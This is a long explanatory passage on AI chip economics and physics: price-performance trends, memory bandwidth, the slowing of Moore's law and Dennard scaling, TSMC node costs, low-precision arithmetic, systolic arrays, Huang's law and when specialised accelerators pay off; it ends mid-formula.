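A longer comparison suggests that the recent rate isn't a fluke. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but does about 200 times as much computation, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine years, that also works out at about 49% a year, or about 43% if the GB300's extra speed from 4-bit arithmetic isn't counted. For AI chips, 40 to 50% a year is a reasonable estimate, and the 33% figure is better suited to GPUs in general. How long the improvement can last depends on its sources, which are smaller transistors and designs specialised for AI.

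### Speed, electricity and memory

Price-performance is the right measure when a buyer is limited by money, but other limits call for other measures. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that the speed of a single chip on 16-bit numbers has risen 36% a year, with extra gains from new number formats and matrix circuits. Faster chips are especially useful for training, because a developer needs fewer of them for the same computing power and passes less data between them.

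For a company that is short of electricity, energy efficiency matters more. It has improved about 40% a year in leading chips, doubling every two years, according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The H100 does up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each watt. But efficiency is improving much more slowly than capacity is growing. If compute sold grows 2.5x a year and compute per watt grows 1.4x, the power needed by each year's new chips grows about 1.8x. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that by January 2026 the chips in its data had a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100e and would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the data centre.

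Inference speed often depends on memory bandwidth instead, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token. If a model uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token, at 8 bits each, the chip has to read 70 gigabytes each time. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100's bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can read those weights at most 48 times a second. That limits one user to 48 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. The H200, at 4.8 terabytes per second, could reach 69 tokens a second, and the Blackwell B200, at 8 terabytes per second, could reach 114. Serving several users with each read of the weights makes better use of the arithmetic units. Training applies the same weights to many more examples at once, so FLOP/s is usually the better guide to training speed.

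Memory bandwidth used to improve much more slowly than arithmetic speed. In the analysis that ALLPCB republished, chip bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years and arithmetic speed every 2.3 years, a gap that engineers call the memory wall. The difference in growth has been smaller in recent chips. The B200 has 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth, which is close to the increase in 8-bit speed.

The total bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 reached 70 million terabytes per second in early 2026 and had been growing 4.1x a year, according to Epoch AI. That is faster than the 3.3x for arithmetic, but the two rates aren't strictly comparable. The 3.3x estimate is based on sales in each quarter, while the bandwidth figure is a running total that started from zero, which makes its early growth very fast. Still, the bandwidth data show no sign that the world's capacity for inference has been growing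 more slowly than its capacity for training.

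## Does Moore's law still make computing cheaper?

People use "Moore's law" for three claims: that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years, that each transistor gets cheaper, and that transistors get faster or use less energy. All three held for about thirty years. Clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s. The cost of a transistor stopped falling somewhere between 2012 and 2025, depending on whose figures are right. Chips still gain transistors, though more slowly, and each new node still saves energy.

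### What Moore predicted

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) is mainly about cost. Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratories at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company, pointed out that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of its package over more of them, but also makes it more likely that one will fail and ruin the chip. At any given time, therefore, the cost per component is lowest at a certain number of components per chip. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling every year. Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975, and the cost of each component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970.

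By 1975, the number of components on the most complex chips had roughly matched Moore's forecast. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed the 65,000-fold increase since 1959 to three causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger, finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely, and circuit designs that wasted less space had contributed the remaining factor of about 100. Moore thought better designs could add at most another factor of four, so he predicted that doubling would slow to once every two years by the end of the decade.

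That forecast held up well. Going from 65,000 components in 1975 to the 80 billion transistors of Nvidia's H100 in 2022 means one doubling every 2.3 years on average.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Smaller transistors used to be faster as well as cheaper. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to

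P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise its voltage), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Suppose engineers shrink everything by 30%. Capacitance and voltage fall by 30%, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power then halves, and so does its area. A chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, and give off no more heat. The table shows how this changes if the voltage can't fall.

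| One 30% shrink | Capacitance | Voltage | Clock | Power per transistor | Power per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage falls too (Dennard's rule) | 0.7x | 0.7x | 1.4x | 0.5x | 1x |
| Voltage fixed, clock rises | 0.7x | 1x | 1.4x | 1x | 2x |
| Voltage and clock both fixed | 0.7x | 1x | 1x | 0.7x | 1.4x |

Engineers cut the supply voltage from 5 volts in the early 1990s to about 1.2 volts around 2005, according to *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, while clock speeds climbed to 3 billion cycles a second (3 GHz). The energy of each switch is proportional to the square of the voltage, so that cut alone reduced it about 17-fold. Voltage has hardly fallen since. Chips made with CMOS, the standard type of digital circuit, now run at roughly 0.7 volts, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which reduces the energy per switch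 by less than another factor of three.

Leakage stopped the supply voltage from falling. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. If the supply voltage drops, the threshold has to drop too or the transistor becomes slow, but a transistor with a low threshold leaks some current even when it is off. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts can increase this leakage up to tenfold. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of an older, leaky type would waste 520 watts while idle, compared with an H100's total power budget of 700 watts.

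Because voltage had stopped falling, raising the clock at each new node would have doubled the heat from every square millimetre. Intel cancelled a planned processor, Tejas, in 2004 because it ran too hot, and chipmakers began adding more cores instead of making each one faster. The H100 runs at 1.83 GHz, slower than a good desktop processor of 2005. The low clock speed does little harm to AI, since matrix multiplication splits easily across thousands of arithmetic units. But as the last row of the table shows, each shrink adds heat per square millimetre even at a constant clock, so AI chips need more and more power and cooling.

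### What a new node delivers now

TSMC calls its 3 nm and 2 nm nodes N3 and N2, and N3E and N2P are refined versions of them. After that it switches to ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre, so A16 is "1.6 nm". The table gives TSMC's own claims. A customer can take the extra speed or the power saving, but not both in full.

| Step | Density | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Production |
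|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3 | Up to 1.7x, logic only | Up to 15% higher | Up to 30% lower | 2022 |
| N3E to N2 | Over 1.15x | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | 2025 |
| N2P to A16 | Up to 1.10x | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | 2027 |
| N2 to A14 | Over 1.2x, logic only | Up to 15% higher | Up to 30% lower | 2028 |
| A14 to A13 | 1.06x | – | – | 2029 |

TSMC had aimed to have A16 ready in 2026 but now lists it for 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*. At its April 2026 symposium, TSMC (2026) also announced N2U, a 2028 version of N2 that is only 2 to 3% denser than N2P.

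These are small steps by historical standards. Going from N2 to A13 should make logic about 1.3 times denser in four years, whereas doubling every two years would make it four times denser.

On-chip memory has shrunk less than logic. Processors keep the data they are working on in SRAM (static random-access memory), which usually takes six transistors per bit. A bit of SRAM occupies about 0.021 square micrometres at both N5 and N3E, and N2 brought only a modest reduction. If SRAM fills a quarter of a die and doesn't shrink, while the logic around it gets 1.7 times denser, the whole die gets only about 1.45 times denser.

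Gains in energy efficiency have held up better than gains in density. Multiplying the best-case power savings for N3, N2 and A16 gives about a 2.6-fold improvement in efficiency between 2020, when N5 entered production, and 2027, or about 14% a year. The efficiency of leading AI chips has been improving by about 40% a year, so new nodes probably account for less than half of that improvement, and changes in chip design for most of the rest.

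### Are transistors still getting cheaper?

The cost of a transistor depends on the price of the wafer and how many working transistors it yields:

cost per transistor = wafer price / (transistors per wafer × yield)

TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so the available figures come from press reports. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives $18,000 to $20,000 per wafer for N3 and, citing the newspaper China Times, about $30,000 for N2. TSMC was reportedly considering charging up to $45,000 for A16. The website Live in the Future puts the density gain from N3 to N2 at 15 to 23%, in line with TSMC's figure of "over 1.15x".

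Assuming equal yields, if an N2 wafer costs $30,000, an N3 wafer costs $20,000 and N2 is 23% denser, a transistor costs 22% more on N2 than on N3. If the N3 wafer costs $18,000 and N2 is only 15% denser, the increase is 45%. Even under the more favourable assumptions, an N2 wafer would have to cost less than about $24,600 for transistors to get cheaper. If an A16 wafer costs $45,000 and A16 is 10% denser than N2, a transistor would cost 36% more on A16 than on N2.

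On these figures, the newest transistors are no cheaper at launch. Sources disagree about when the cost per transistor stopped falling and whether the reversal will last. TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* reports that in the industry's early decades, each node doubled density and the cost of a transistor fell 20 to 30% a year.

Some in the industry say transistors stopped getting cheaper at the 28 nm node, which TSMC began mass-producing around 2012. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops 3D chips, argued this in 2014, and Milind Shah of Google later found the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. In Shah's analysis, the cost of 100 million gates (small groups of transistors) has stayed flat from one node to the next since then, and is slightly higher overall. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in September 2022 that falling chip prices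 were "a story of the past", as quoted in Every's *The End of Moore's Law?* (2023). Because Huang sells expensive chips, his remark is weaker evidence than Shah's analysis.

Other figures suggest that the cost per transistor kept falling for longer. According to Live in the Future, a 3 nm wafer cost about 80% more than a 7 nm wafer did in 2018, while TSMC advertised logic 1.8 times denser at N5 and another 1.7 times denser at N3. These figures imply that the cost of a logic transistor fell by about 40% from 7 nm to 3 nm. SRAM and other circuits shrank much less, so the saving on a whole chip was far smaller, and there may have been none. Much of the disagreement could come from which transistors analysts count.

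Bajarin (2026) takes a position between the two in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*. In his firm's model, costs stay nearly flat through N3E and then rise. He estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 at N5 and about $11 at A16, with a plausible range from the high single digits to the low teens. The model is proprietary, so outsiders can't check it, and Bajarin is more confident in the direction of the trend than in the specific figures.

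The reported wafer prices include TSMC's profit, which is one reason to doubt that its costs have risen as much. Bajarin estimates that a factory able to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs $28 to $30 billion at N2 and A16. If such a factory runs at full capacity for five years, it processes 3 million wafers, so the construction and equipment cost per wafer has risen from about $5,300 to between $9,300 and $10,000. That increase is less than $5,000, while the price of a wafer rose by $10,000 or more between N3 and N2 alone. Some of the gap is surely due to extra materials and processing, and some is probably due to TSMC's ability to charge more when customers want more wafers than it can make.

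TSMC also plans to raise prices by 5 to 10% from 2027, including on old nodes such as 28 nm, according to a Nikkei Asia report that The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027* summarises. A 28 nm transistor will then cost more for reasons unrelated to physics. N2 transistors could get cheaper as yields improve, or if demand for AI chips weakens.

According to TechInsights' *Moore's Law broken?*, Moore said in the 1990s that his law would fail if the cost of a given area of silicon rose by more than 30%. That cost reportedly rose by at least 50% from N3 to N2.

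Expensive transistors matter less for AI, though. The 80 billion transistors of an H100 cost about $430 to make at Bajarin's N5 figure and would cost $880 at his A16 figure. The difference is less than 2% of the $26,000 that buyers were paying for an H100 in 2025, whereas the same rise in transistor costs would matter much more to a phone maker.

### Why each step costs more

Factories for new nodes need more equipment, and it is more expensive. The most advanced fabrication tools already cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and the consultancy Simon-Kucher expects the generation of EUV machines due in the early 2030s to cost more than $700 million apiece. Chipmakers used to carry over much of their old equipment (60 to 70% at the last major transition, according to Bajarin), but the changes at N2 and A16 make a lot of it obsolete. Few companies can afford this. By Simon-Kucher's count,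 a dozen manufacturers competed at the leading edge in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026.

Research has become more expensive too. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses Moore's law as its main example of a wider decline in research productivity. It defines productivity in this case as the growth rate of chip density divided by the effective number of researchers, which is the industry's research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Density grew at a steady 35% a year, doubling every two years, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier version of the paper, says productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. At that rate, the number of researchers needed for each doubling of density doubles about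 every ten years.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, a chip is over 30 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds tens of millions of times as much density as the first. It seems odd to call researchers less productive for needing 25 times the effort (the figure in the earlier version) to do that. This is a reasonable complaint about how to define productivity, but the industry still has to keep expanding its research if chip density is to keep rising by the same percentage each year. Density growth has slowed anyway since the period Bloom and colleagues studied.

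### New transistors, backside power and stacking

Chipmakers have changed the shape of the transistor to control leakage. Older transistors were flat, with the gate on top of the channel that carries the current. In the 2010s, manufacturers moved to FinFETs, whose channel is a raised fin with the gate on three sides. This cut leakage by orders of magnitude. TSMC's N2 process uses nanosheets, thin layers of silicon surrounded by the gate. Since the gate can't enclose the channel any further, this source of improvement may be nearly used up.

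A16 adds backside power, which moves the wires that deliver power to the back of the wafer. In earlier chips, these wires compete for space above the transistors with the wires that carry signals. Moving them frees room for signals and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. The whole gain is up to 10% more speed or 20% less power (the A16 row in the table above), and it probably comes only once per design. TSMC plans to bring backside power to the A14 generation in 2029, under the name A12.

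Chipmakers can also use more silicon in each package. TSMC now makes CoWoS packages with 5.5 times the area of the largest die that a lithography machine can print. It plans to reach 14 times the area of that die in 2028, with room for about ten large processor dies and 20 stacks of memory, and 40 times in 2029. Moore foresaw something like this in 1965, when he wrote that it might be cheaper to build large systems out of smaller pieces, packaged separately and then connected.

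Larger packages save energy and time in moving data, but they don't make transistors cheaper, since the customer pays for every extra die. Ho and colleagues list typical energy use: about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 16-bit operation, 0.6 to send one bit across a chip and about 5 to fetch one bit from memory chips. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes around 500 times as much energy as operating on it. Putting dies closer together shortens the wires. TSMC is also starting to put optical links inside the package, which it says will use half the power of the plug-in modules that now connect racks of servers.

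Stacking processor dies shortens the wires further. TSMC expects to stack one A14 die on another by 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as in its N2 stacks. Stacking also lets a designer put SRAM, which gains little from a new node, on a separate die made on an older, cheaper node. But stacks are harder to cool than the flat chips Moore described in 1965, which he said would stay cool because every component has a surface close by. Two busy processor dies in a stack must shed twice the heat of one die through the same top surface, so stacking suits memory better than it suits a second processor running at full power.

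### How close are the physical limits?

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips could ever get. They added up the two main uses of energy in an operation, switching transistors and charging wires:

E = (N × Q) + (N × C × L × V²)

N is the number of transistors that switch, each of which is assumed to charge a wire too. Q is the energy per switch, C is a wire's capacitance per unit length, L is the average wire length, and V is the voltage.

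Q has a physical lower limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information releases at least a few times 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A transistor working at that minimum would make constant errors, and reliable operation takes perhaps 10 to 100 times more energy. The low estimate for N starts from a bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers, which needs about 300 transistors. If a tenth of them switch at a time, that makes 30 switches. The high estimate is 3,000, mostly to allow for control circuitry. The calculation also assumes that the voltage falls to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts and that the wires shrink along with the transistors.

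Repeatedly drawing random values from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of an H100 after adjusting for number format. The standard deviation is a factor of five, so anything from 40 to 1,000 times is quite plausible. If efficiency kept improving 40% a year from the H100's launch in 2022, chips would reach the central estimate around 2038, and the low and high ends of that range around 2033 and 2043.

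Real chips would probably stop improving sooner. The estimate includes only the energy used by the short wires around the arithmetic circuits and leaves out the much larger amount needed to fetch data from memory. It also assumes that engineers can reach very low voltages and nearly eliminate control circuitry, which no one has done in a commercial processor. However, the limit doesn't apply to some radically different designs, such as reversible computing, which would recover the energy stored in a transistor instead of losing it as heat but is very hard to build into digital CMOS.

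A limit on energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can get. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's 2023 price of $30,000, so hardware still matters far more to the total cost. But if hardware kept getting cheaper, electricity would make up a growing share of that cost. Even if chips were free and ran at the estimated efficiency limit, a dollar of electricity would power about 10²² 16-bit operations, about 200 times as many as on an H100.

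## What do specialised accelerators add, and can those gains continue?

Apart from the gains due to smaller transistors, most efficiency gains in AI chips have come from designing them specifically to multiply matrices. Engineers reduced the energy wasted on handling instructions and on calculating with more digits than AI models need. Little of this waste remains, so future gains will depend more on how quickly chips get their data and how well models suit the chips.

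### Why a matrix unit beats an ordinary processor

An ordinary processor spends almost none of its energy on arithmetic. It uses far more to fetch and decode each instruction, find the right numbers and keep track of the order of events. In the talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2023), puts the energy used by one instruction on an Arm processor at 250 picojoules. A 16-bit addition needs only 0.032 picojoules, about one part in 8,000.

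A GPU's cores are simpler, with an overhead of about 30 picojoules per instruction. Nvidia's engineers spread that overhead over more arithmetic by making each instruction do more. The table uses Dally's figures for an old 45 nm process, so the ratios matter more than the absolute values.

| One instruction | Energy for arithmetic | Energy for overhead | Overhead's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
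| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 95% |
| Four multiply-adds | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 21% |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 160 pJ | 30 pJ | 16% |

The matrices in the last two rows are small blocks of a larger matrix. Multiplying two 4-by-4 blocks takes 64 multiply-adds, which is consistent with the energy in the third row. Nvidia calls the circuits that multiply these blocks tensor cores.

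A matrix unit also saves energy by reusing numbers, since fetching a number takes more energy than operating on it. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number takes 5 picojoules even from a small memory right next to the arithmetic unit, while multiplying two such numbers takes 3.7.

Google designed its first TPU to use each number many times after fetching it. The project began in 2013, after Google projected that three minutes of voice search per user per day would double the computing its data centres needed. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, describe the result. The core of the chip is a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each of which can multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the product to a running total. Engineers call such a grid a systolic array, because data move through it in regular beats, as blood does through the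 heart. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) goes through the steps for multiplying a list of inputs by a matrix of weights:

1. The chip loads one weight into each cell, where it stays.
2. On the first beat, the first input enters the top cell of the first column. The cell multiplies it by its weight and passes the product down.
3. On the next beat, the second input enters the second cell of that column. This cell multiplies it by its own weight, adds the product from above and passes the sum down. Meanwhile, the first input moves right into the second column, which starts its own sum one beat behind.
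4. After 256 beats, the first column's finished sum comes out at the bottom. The other columns follow, one beat apart.

More lists of inputs follow the first, so all the cells are soon busy. Each input passes through all 256 columns, so one read from the chip's buffer supplies 256 multiply-adds. At 700 million clock cycles per second, the 65,536 cells perform 92 trillion operations per second, counting multiplications and additions separately.

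Filling and emptying the grid takes time. A batch of B inputs needs 2 × 256 + B beats, so a batch of 256 takes 768 beats, during which the grid is only a third full on average. The TPU avoids much of this loss by loading the next block of weights while the current one is still in use. One 12-byte instruction can keep the grid working for thousands of beats, and control circuits take up 2% of the die.

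Nvidia instead spreads its matrix arithmetic over many small units inside a programmable chip. Its newest generation, Rubin, has 896 tensor cores, according to Tom's Hardware. The TPU also keeps the weights in place and can stream any number of inputs past them, while a tensor core moves both matrices through its grid, according to *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019).

Large grids waste capacity on matrices that don't fit them evenly. The TPU needs nine 256-by-256 blocks to cover a 600-by-600 matrix, which takes 18 microseconds. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that a 512-by-512 grid would need only four blocks but would take 32 microseconds, because each block takes four times as long and more of the cells are idle.

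In Google's tests of its own chip, the TPU ran the company's models 15 to 30 times as fast as an Intel processor or Nvidia's K80 GPU of the same period, with 30 to 80 times the performance per watt. Specialisation explains only part of this lead. The TPU worked on 8-bit integers, while the K80 was rated for floating-point numbers. Google's services also had to respond within about 7 milliseconds, which on one model limited the K80 to 37% of its maximum throughput and the TPU to 80%.

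### From 32 bits to 4

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that holds its digits. The common 16-bit format uses 1, 5 and 10 bits for these. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give finer steps.

Shorter numbers make the arithmetic circuits much smaller. A multiplier works like long multiplication on paper, multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits.

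| Multiplier | Energy per multiplication | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 3.7 pJ | 7,700 µm² |
| 16-bit floating point | 1.1 pJ | 1,640 µm² |
| 8-bit integer | 0.2 pJ | 282 µm² |

By Dally's figures, about 27 of the 8-bit multipliers fit in the space of one 32-bit multiplier. Shorter numbers also need less memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 280 gigabytes at 32 bits, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits, and a chip can read the smaller versions proportionally faster.

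The need for precision limits how few bits each number can use. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If those are the whole numbers from 0 to 15, 1.5 has to be rounded to 1 or 2, an error of 33%. Spacing the values by equal ratios instead of equal steps reduces the worst error to 9%, and a 4-bit floating-point format reduces it to 13%.

A model's weights also vary too much in size for one set of 16 values to fit them all. Nvidia's researchers therefore split the weights into groups of 16 to 64 and give each group its own scale factor. If the largest weight in a group is 0.03, the group can use all 16 values between −0.03 and 0.03. An 8-bit scale for every 16 weights raises the average from 4 to 4.5 bits per weight. Engineers can also reduce a few extreme weights to a set limit, which makes those weights less accurate but leaves finer steps for the rest.

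Nvidia built a test chip that ran BERT, a 2018 language model, with 4-bit numbers and group scaling, and Dally reports negligible loss of accuracy. BERT is tiny by current standards, so this result is weak evidence about frontier models.

Training is harder than inference at 4 bits. Each training step changes the weights by tiny amounts, and a 4-bit weight can't store a change much smaller than the gap between its possible values. Developers can keep a more precise copy of the weights for these updates and use 4 bits only for the multiplications, though rounding errors can still build up.

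Nvidia rates Rubin at 35 petaFLOP/s (35 thousand trillion operations per second) for 4-bit training, twice its 8-bit rate. Nvidia clearly expects customers to train at 4 bits, but a speed rating is not evidence that the resulting models are as good as those trained at 8 bits. Nvidia's claim that Rubin can train a 10-trillion-weight model with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell is a projection. Until there are good comparisons of 4-bit and 8-bit training at frontier scale, 8-bit ratings are the safer basis for estimating training capacity.

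Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers took three halvings. Only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1, and a 2-bit number can have only four values.

### Huang's law, factor by factor

Nvidia's single-chip inference speed rose from 3.94 trillion operations per second for the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion for the H100, about 1,000-fold in roughly ten years. People call this trend Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the Blackwell B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion. The first two columns of figures are Dally's, and the last column is an assessment of the remaining gains.

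| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16x | 32x | Two halvings at most, perhaps none |
| Matrix instructions | 12.5x | 12.5x | Nearly used up |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5x | 3x | Continues, but slowly |
| Sparsity | 2x | 2x | Some, if accuracy holds |
| Larger chips | – | 2x | Continues, but buyers pay for the silicon |
| Product | 1,000x | 4,800x | |

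Shorter numbers and matrix instructions together account for 77% of the gain up to the H100, measured on a logarithmic scale. Moving from 32 to 8 bits gave a 16-fold gain, as the square rule for multipliers predicts, but moving from 8 to 4 bits only doubled the speed. Overhead has fallen to 16% of the energy used by matrix instructions, so removing all of it would improve their efficiency by less than 20%.

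Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. The A100 and H100 can do this when two of every four weights are zero. This doubles the rated speed, but it only helps if a developer has first set half of a model's weights to zero. Dally hopes to go further by skipping more weights, as well as zeros in the data that pass between a model's layers.

Dally's figure for manufacturing probably understates what new nodes contributed. Rahman found that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year, leaving out the extra gains from design, and that rate compounds to 29-fold over eleven years. Matrix units also need many transistors, and a chip made on the K20X's 28 nm process could not have held the H100's 80 billion. So new nodes made some of the design gains possible, and slower progress in manufacturing will limit future designs as well.

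The newest chips show how much the trend depends on which rating one follows.

| Peak speed, petaFLOP/s | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin | H100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rating, with sparsity | 4 (8-bit) | 20 (4-bit) | 50 (4-bit) | 12.5x |
| 4-bit, dense | – | 10 | 35 | – |
| 8-bit, dense | 2 | 5 | 17.5 | 8.8x |
| 16-bit, dense | 1 | – | 4 | 4x |

Nvidia's highest speed rating grew 12.5-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 1.9x a year, nearly the pace of Huang's law. The 16-bit rating grew 4-fold, or 41% a year. Blackwell and Rubin each use two large dies where the H100 has one, so the 16-bit speed of each die only doubled in four years, or 19% a year. The 8-bit rating grew faster because Rubin devotes more of its circuitry to short number formats, and Nvidia can't keep increasing that share once those formats take up most of the arithmetic area.

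Comparisons between generations can also mix different performance ratings. SiliconANGLE (2026) compares Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s with Blackwell's 10, a fivefold gain, but the first figure includes sparsity and the second doesn't. The gain is 3.5x if both figures exclude sparsity and 2.5x if both include it. Dally's chart of Huang's law is labelled in 8-bit integer operations, and on that measure Rubin is about eight times slower than the H100. Nvidia has presumably used the chip area for floating-point circuits instead.

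Merritt writes in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, that each new processor now needs new inventions, whereas engineers once relied on smaller transistors. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from the thousandfold gain. Dally expected about another 10x in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. If Nvidia can achieve it, that would sustain growth of 40% a year for about seven years.

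### When does extra arithmetic go unused?

The roofline formula shows when memory bandwidth, and not arithmetic, sets a chip's speed:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is how much arithmetic a job does for each byte it reads from memory. Dividing a chip's peak arithmetic speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations per byte a job needs to keep the chip's arithmetic units fully busy. Below that number, memory bandwidth limits the job's speed, so adding arithmetic units doesn't make it faster.

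Jouppi and colleagues applied the formula to the first TPU, whose memory supplied only 34 gigabytes per second. To keep the chip's grid busy, a model had to perform about 1,350 multiply-adds for every byte of weights. Four of Google's six main applications performed between 64 and 200, and these four types of work made up about 90% of the TPU's use. For the application at 200, the formula predicts 13.6 trillion operations per second, counting each multiply-add as two operations. The measured speed was 12.3 trillion, compared with the chip's peak of 92 trillion. Giving the TPU the K80's faster memory would have roughly tripled its average performance, while a faster clock alone would have made almost no difference.

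Rubin has a similar problem when it serves a chatbot. Its 8-bit speed is 17.5 petaFLOP/s, and Nvidia's product page lists its memory bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second (Tom's Hardware gives 22), so it can do about 911 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Each 8-bit weight is one byte, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition per user in a batch. Rubin therefore needs about 456 users per batch to keep its arithmetic units busy, up from about 295 on the H100.

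With 32 users, the job does 64 operations per byte, and Rubin reaches 1.2 petaFLOP/s, 7% of its peak. Rubin is still 5.7 times as fast as an H100 on this job, which matches the increase in bandwidth but falls short of the 8.8-fold increase in arithmetic speed. Switching the weights to 4 bits would speed up the job, because the chip could read twice as many weights per second.

Long conversations tighten the limit. The chip stores intermediate results for each user's text and must reread them for every new token. Users don't share these results, so larger batches don't reduce how much of this data the chip reads per user.

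Cerebras and Groq sell chips that avoid outside memory during inference by keeping the whole model in fast memory on the chip. These chips answer very quickly but hold much less data. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a 2026 podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia, Patel doubts that a model with over 10 trillion weights and a long context would fit on a Cerebras system. Nvidia offers racks of a Groq chip to work alongside Rubin, which suggests it expects different chips to handle different parts of inference.

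### Linking chips and fitting models to them

Nvidia connects 72 Rubin GPUs in one rack so that a large model can be spread across them and they act as a single accelerator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Each GPU can exchange 3 terabytes per second with others in the rack but only 0.45 with the network outside. A model with 10 trillion 8-bit weights would fill about half of the rack's 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory.

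Linking GPUs also helps to fill batches. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of weights, called experts. This saves arithmetic but leaves fewer tokens to share each weight. If a token uses one expert in 32, a Rubin system would need about 14,600 users at once, instead of 456, to keep the arithmetic on the experts at full speed. Placing different experts on different GPUs lets each expert collect tokens from users across the whole rack.

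Google can link about 8,000 of its TPUs at very high speed, but without a central switch, so data may have to pass through other chips on the way. Nvidia's switches give any two GPUs in the rack a more direct path, but they connect far fewer chips. A developer might prefer either design, depending on how its model moves data.

Patel argues that the largest gains now come from designing the model, software and chip together. He says the Chinese company DeepSeek sized the experts in its V3 model to suit Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and those in V4 to suit Nvidia's Blackwell and Huawei's chips. TPUs run DeepSeek's models badly, partly because their matrix units are a different size, but they run Google's own models very well.

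On Patel's benchmark, DeepSeek's performance improved about 30-fold from Hopper to Blackwell in the best setups. Blackwell's dense 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast, so most of the gain must come from other sources, such as numbers with fewer bits, more memory bandwidth, larger groups of linked chips and better software. Because the 30-fold figure comes from the best setups, it shouldn't be used as a measure of computing capacity in general. Patel also claims that doubling performance at three levels can yield 100x instead of 8x if engineers design them together, but this is an illustration, not a measurement.

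### When is a new chip worth designing?

A specialised chip pays off when the saving per chip, multiplied by the number of chips, exceeds the fixed cost of designing it. If a new chip did an H100's work for 10% less than the H100's 2025 price of $26,000, it would save $2,600. The buyer would then need about 31,000 chips to recover a design cost of $80 million, or about 310,000 to recover $800 million. Nvidia sold millions of Blackwells in their first year, so the largest buyers of AI chips can easily reach these volumes.

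The $80 million comes from Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, who estimated the cost of a leading-edge design at the time and put one on an older process at about $30 million. Their model also includes the improvement of general-purpose chips, because a buyer who waits can get a better one. Specialising is worthwhile if

speed-up ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

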